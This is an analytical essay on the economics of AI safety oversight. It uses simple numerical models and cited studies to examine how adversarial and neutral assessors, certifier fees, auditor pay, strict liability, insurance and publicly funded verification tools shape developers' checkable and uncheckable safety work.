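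An opponent with better evidence than the developer can make the developer too cautious. Suppose a familiar safeguard is worth 10 for certain, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The opponent always learns the outcome, the developer never has evidence, and the regulator expects the familiar safeguard. If the developer tries the new one and it fails, the opponent reveals the failure. If it succeeds, the opponent says nothing, and the regulator assumes the developer used the familiar safeguard. The developer therefore stays with the familiar one and gives up 40 points of safety on average. This outcome depends on what the regulator expects, since there is another equilibrium in which it expects the new safeguard and the developer chooses it.

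A regulator would struggle to give an assessor opposed to the developer the right amount of access. A neutral assessor is a safer choice, because giving it more access always helps and never makes the developer too cautious. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are meant to be neutral, but limits on what they can publish reduce the benefit. If a developer could block unfavorable findings, the assessor would only give it more favorable ones to show.

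The percentages also assume that no outcome is worse than zero. If the best measure is worth 100 and the worst possible outcome is −1,000, a floor of 75% becomes

0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −175.

Partial access may therefore be adequate for ordinary product faults but not where a hidden failure could be catastrophic.

This applies when evidence is equally likely to exist for every measure. An assessor who can only rerun tests and inspect equipment will expose a failed G but won't learn how much uncheckable work a developer has done, though one who can spend months talking to engineers might.

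### Who pays the assessor?

The way outside assessors are paid can undermine their work. *How to Sell Hard Information (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020)* studies a certifier who charges sellers for testing an asset, for disclosing the result, or for both. At the start, everyone, including the seller, has the same information about the asset's value. If a seller discloses no result, buyers can't tell whether the asset failed the test or was never tested.

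Suppose a certifier offers the test for free to the developer whose system is at 100 or 0, but charges 49 points to disclose the result. If the regulator rated silent developers at 50, one that passed would pay the fee and end up with 51. Every developer therefore takes the test, the regulator realizes that the silent ones have failed, and their rating falls to 0. Developers now average 25.5 points, compared with 50 without a certifier, and the certifier collects the other 24.5. If the evidence affects only the price of an asset, society gains nothing from the certification.

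Haghpanah and colleagues find that a certifier that wants to be sure of a high income will choose a noisy test with many possible scores, even if a perfectly accurate test is available, and will always charge for disclosure. They conclude that a profitable certification industry isn't evidence that certification benefits anyone but the certifiers.

In AI safety, unlike in the certification model, a regulator can use the evidence to stop a dangerous release, so the information can be worth far more than the fee. The certifier still has the same reasons to prefer a noisy test. A regulator could remove those reasons by choosing the test, fixing the fee and receiving every result, but it would also have to require the test, because developers might not take it otherwise.

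Letting developers choose their certifiers creates another problem, because a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Several US proposals would let private organizations, licensed by the government, check developers' safety work. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five such organizations, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay these organizations.

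Supporters of the plan reply that private organizations understand the technology better than a government agency does and that competition keeps their methods up to date. These are good reasons to use private assessors, but not to let developers choose them. A regulator could assign the assessors and pay them from a levy on the industry.

Government funding alone doesn't solve the problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors can invest in good tools or save money by doing lower-quality audits, and the government can't tell which they have done. Companies can tell, and some behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

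Rewarding auditors for catching unsafe behavior fails because much of a good auditor's value is in deterrence, which the reward doesn't cover. Suppose good tools cost an auditor 1 per company and the government pays 3 for each company caught. Once companies learn that an auditor is good, they behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1 per company. Auditors then stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to taking risks.

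Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With the same numbers, a good auditor whose companies behave earns 3 − 1 = 2. A poor auditor whose companies take risks earns 3 unless the government discovers what the auditor missed. Good auditing pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of those cases, so the government still needs its own investigators. For a danger that hasn't yet caused visible harm, even a capable government might discover far fewer. Bova et al. also warn that where the risks turn out to be low, stronger auditing may slow companies down for little benefit.

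### Paying for harm instead of proving safety

A developer that had to pay for any harm it caused would have a reason to prevent that harm, whether or not anyone could see how it did so. Grossman proposed a version of this for a seller that knows how likely its product is to break down but can't convincingly tell buyers. He assumed that everyone would be able to see whether the product broke down, so the seller could offer a warranty that paid out if it did.

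Suppose a product is worth 100 to a customer if it works and 40 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays the customer 60 after a breakdown, so the customer gets 100 either way and will pay up to 100 without knowing anything about quality. After warranty payments, a seller keeps an average of 100 − 6 = 94 if the product breaks down 10% of the time, and 100 − 30 = 70 if it breaks down half the time.

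A seller could instead charge 90 and offer to pay 30 after a breakdown. With a breakdown chance of *p*, it would keep 90 − 30*p* on average, compared with 100 − 60*p* under the full warranty. The partial warranty is therefore more profitable only if *p* is above one third. The customer gains 10 if the product works and loses 20 if it breaks down, so the average gain is 10 − 30*p*, which is negative in exactly those cases. Customers can work out that any seller who prefers the partial warranty is offering them a bad deal, so they refuse it. Grossman shows that even a monopolist ends up offering the full warranty, whatever the quality of its product.

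A customer with a full warranty doesn't need to know how good the product is, so the seller doesn't need to prove its quality. Grossman's model takes quality as given, but if the seller can still improve it, a full warranty also makes the seller bear the whole loss from poor work. In the two-effort model, this raises the developer's own stake from 0.6 to 1. Checkable and uncheckable effort then both reach their first-best level of 0.67, and the regulator doesn't have to measure either.

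The regulator should also stop rewarding proof as liability takes over. If it kept its reward of 0.2, checkable effort would rise to 0.93 and uncheckable effort would fall to 0.53. The net benefit would drop from 0.667 to 0.640.

Legal liability can have the same effect as a warranty without the seller's agreement, but this depends on the type of liability. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same result, because customers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk. The firm includes the cost of harm in its price whether the news about the risk is good or bad. Under *negligence*, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms then take the required care and owe nothing, so all the problems with disclosure return.

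A negligence rule may also bring back the bias towards provable work. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the court sees how much care a firm took, but a real court will find it easier to confirm that a developer encrypted its model's weights than that its engineers felt free to speak up. A developer worried about lawsuits would therefore spend more on encryption. Strict liability avoids this because the court only has to establish that the system caused the harm.

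### Harms that are too large or too late

Grossman's argument requires that people can see when a product breaks down, that the buyer can't affect how likely this is, and that the seller can pay. AI products meet these conditions for some everyday harms, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, but the worst harms don't meet all three.

If a developer with assets of $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, it can pay for only a tenth of it. Its stake in preventing that accident is therefore about 0.1, even under strict liability. If the harm also appears ten years later, and the company discounts future money at 15% a year, the stake falls to about 0.025. It is lower still if the company might no longer exist by then, or if victims couldn't prove which system was responsible.

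Liability could then draw effort away from the largest dangers. Suppose everyday safety and protection against catastrophe compete for staff as strongly as in the earlier example (γ = 0.5). A developer with a stake of 1 in everyday harms and 0.1 in catastrophes would do no work aimed only at catastrophes. The real effect would be milder because some everyday safety work also reduces catastrophic risk, but courts still can't create an incentive through damages that a developer can't pay.

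Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. AI Frontiers recommends it as an alternative to letting developers choose their own certifiers, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money. The insurer can also pay for harms that would bankrupt the developer, and it has reason to charge unsafe developers more before any accident.

However, an insurer can base its premium only on what it knows. Suppose the developer could pay for all the harm it might cause, but an insurer covers 90% of it and sets the premium according to checkable work alone. The developer still gets the full value of 1 from each unit of checkable work, through fewer losses and a lower premium, but only 0.1 from each unit of uncheckable work. At γ = 0.5, it does 1 unit of checkable work and no uncheckable work. This is absolute over-investment in checkable work, and the net benefit is 0.5, less than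 the 0.56 from an uninsured developer with a stake of 0.6 and no reward for proof.

Grossman noticed something similar in ordinary markets. He could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. A separate insurer would give sellers the same incentive only if it knew how good each seller was and priced its policies accordingly, which he thought was rare.

An insurer has more reason than a certifier to find out whether a developer has done safety work that is hard to check. It can interview staff, investigate near misses and require the developer to pay a large deductible on every claim. These methods should work best for harms that happen often enough for the insurer to learn from them. The insurer would have little experience for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened, and the damage might exceed its capital. Insurance and liability are therefore a promising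 way to encourage uncheckable work that prevents frequent, traceable harm, but a weak remedy for the risks that most worry regulators.

### What if more safety work could be proved?

Instead of changing the rules, a government could pay for tools that turn uncheckable measures into checkable ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to do so soon. It argues that AI is reducing the cost of measurable work faster than people can reduce the cost of checking it, so companies will find it profitable to use systems that nobody has properly verified. The paper calls for governments to treat verification tools as public goods.

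A new tool lets developers earn credit for a measure they had neglected, but it can also draw effort away from work that remains unprovable. To compare these effects, we can add a third kind of work to the two-effort model, with every pair competing at γ = 0.5. Each unit of work is worth 1 to society and 0.6 to the developer, and the regulator adds a reward of 0.2 if it is provable. At first only measure 1 is provable, and the new tool makes measure 2 provable too.

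| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 (never provable) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| After the tool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| First best | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The tool more than doubles the work on measure 2 and ends the absolute over-investment in measure 1. It also halves the work on measure 3, which was already too low. Overall it is worth having, because the developer had neglected measure 2 as badly as measure 3.

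The answer changes if measure 3 mainly protects outsiders. Suppose each unit is worth 2 to society but still only 0.6 to the developer, who therefore makes the same choices as before. The developer's safety work is worth 1.2 in total with or without the tool, but it costs more with the tool, so the net benefit falls from 0.84 to 0.77. A tool that proves something useful can therefore do harm if it draws staff from much more valuable work that outsiders still cannot see.

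The government can limit that harm by choosing which tools to fund. Funding better tests for measures that developers can already prove may strengthen the bias, as such tests did with G. Funding a way to prove a neglected measure is more likely to help, especially if that measure doesn't need the same staff as the work that remains unseen. The regulator can also reduce its reward for proof when a new tool arrives, or protect some staff time for work that no tool covers.

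Using AI systems as checkers could ease the shortage of human experts, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a system and its AI checker may share the same blind spots, which would create false confidence. An AI checker could shift effort towards a measure without giving the regulator hard evidence that the measure works.

Developers may not build the most useful tools. A company gains most from a tool that proves something it already does well, and has little reason to pay for one that would expose its weaknesses or help its rivals prove their strengths. Public funders could pay for those tools instead, but they would need to consider what developers are neglecting as well as what researchers are close to being able to measure.
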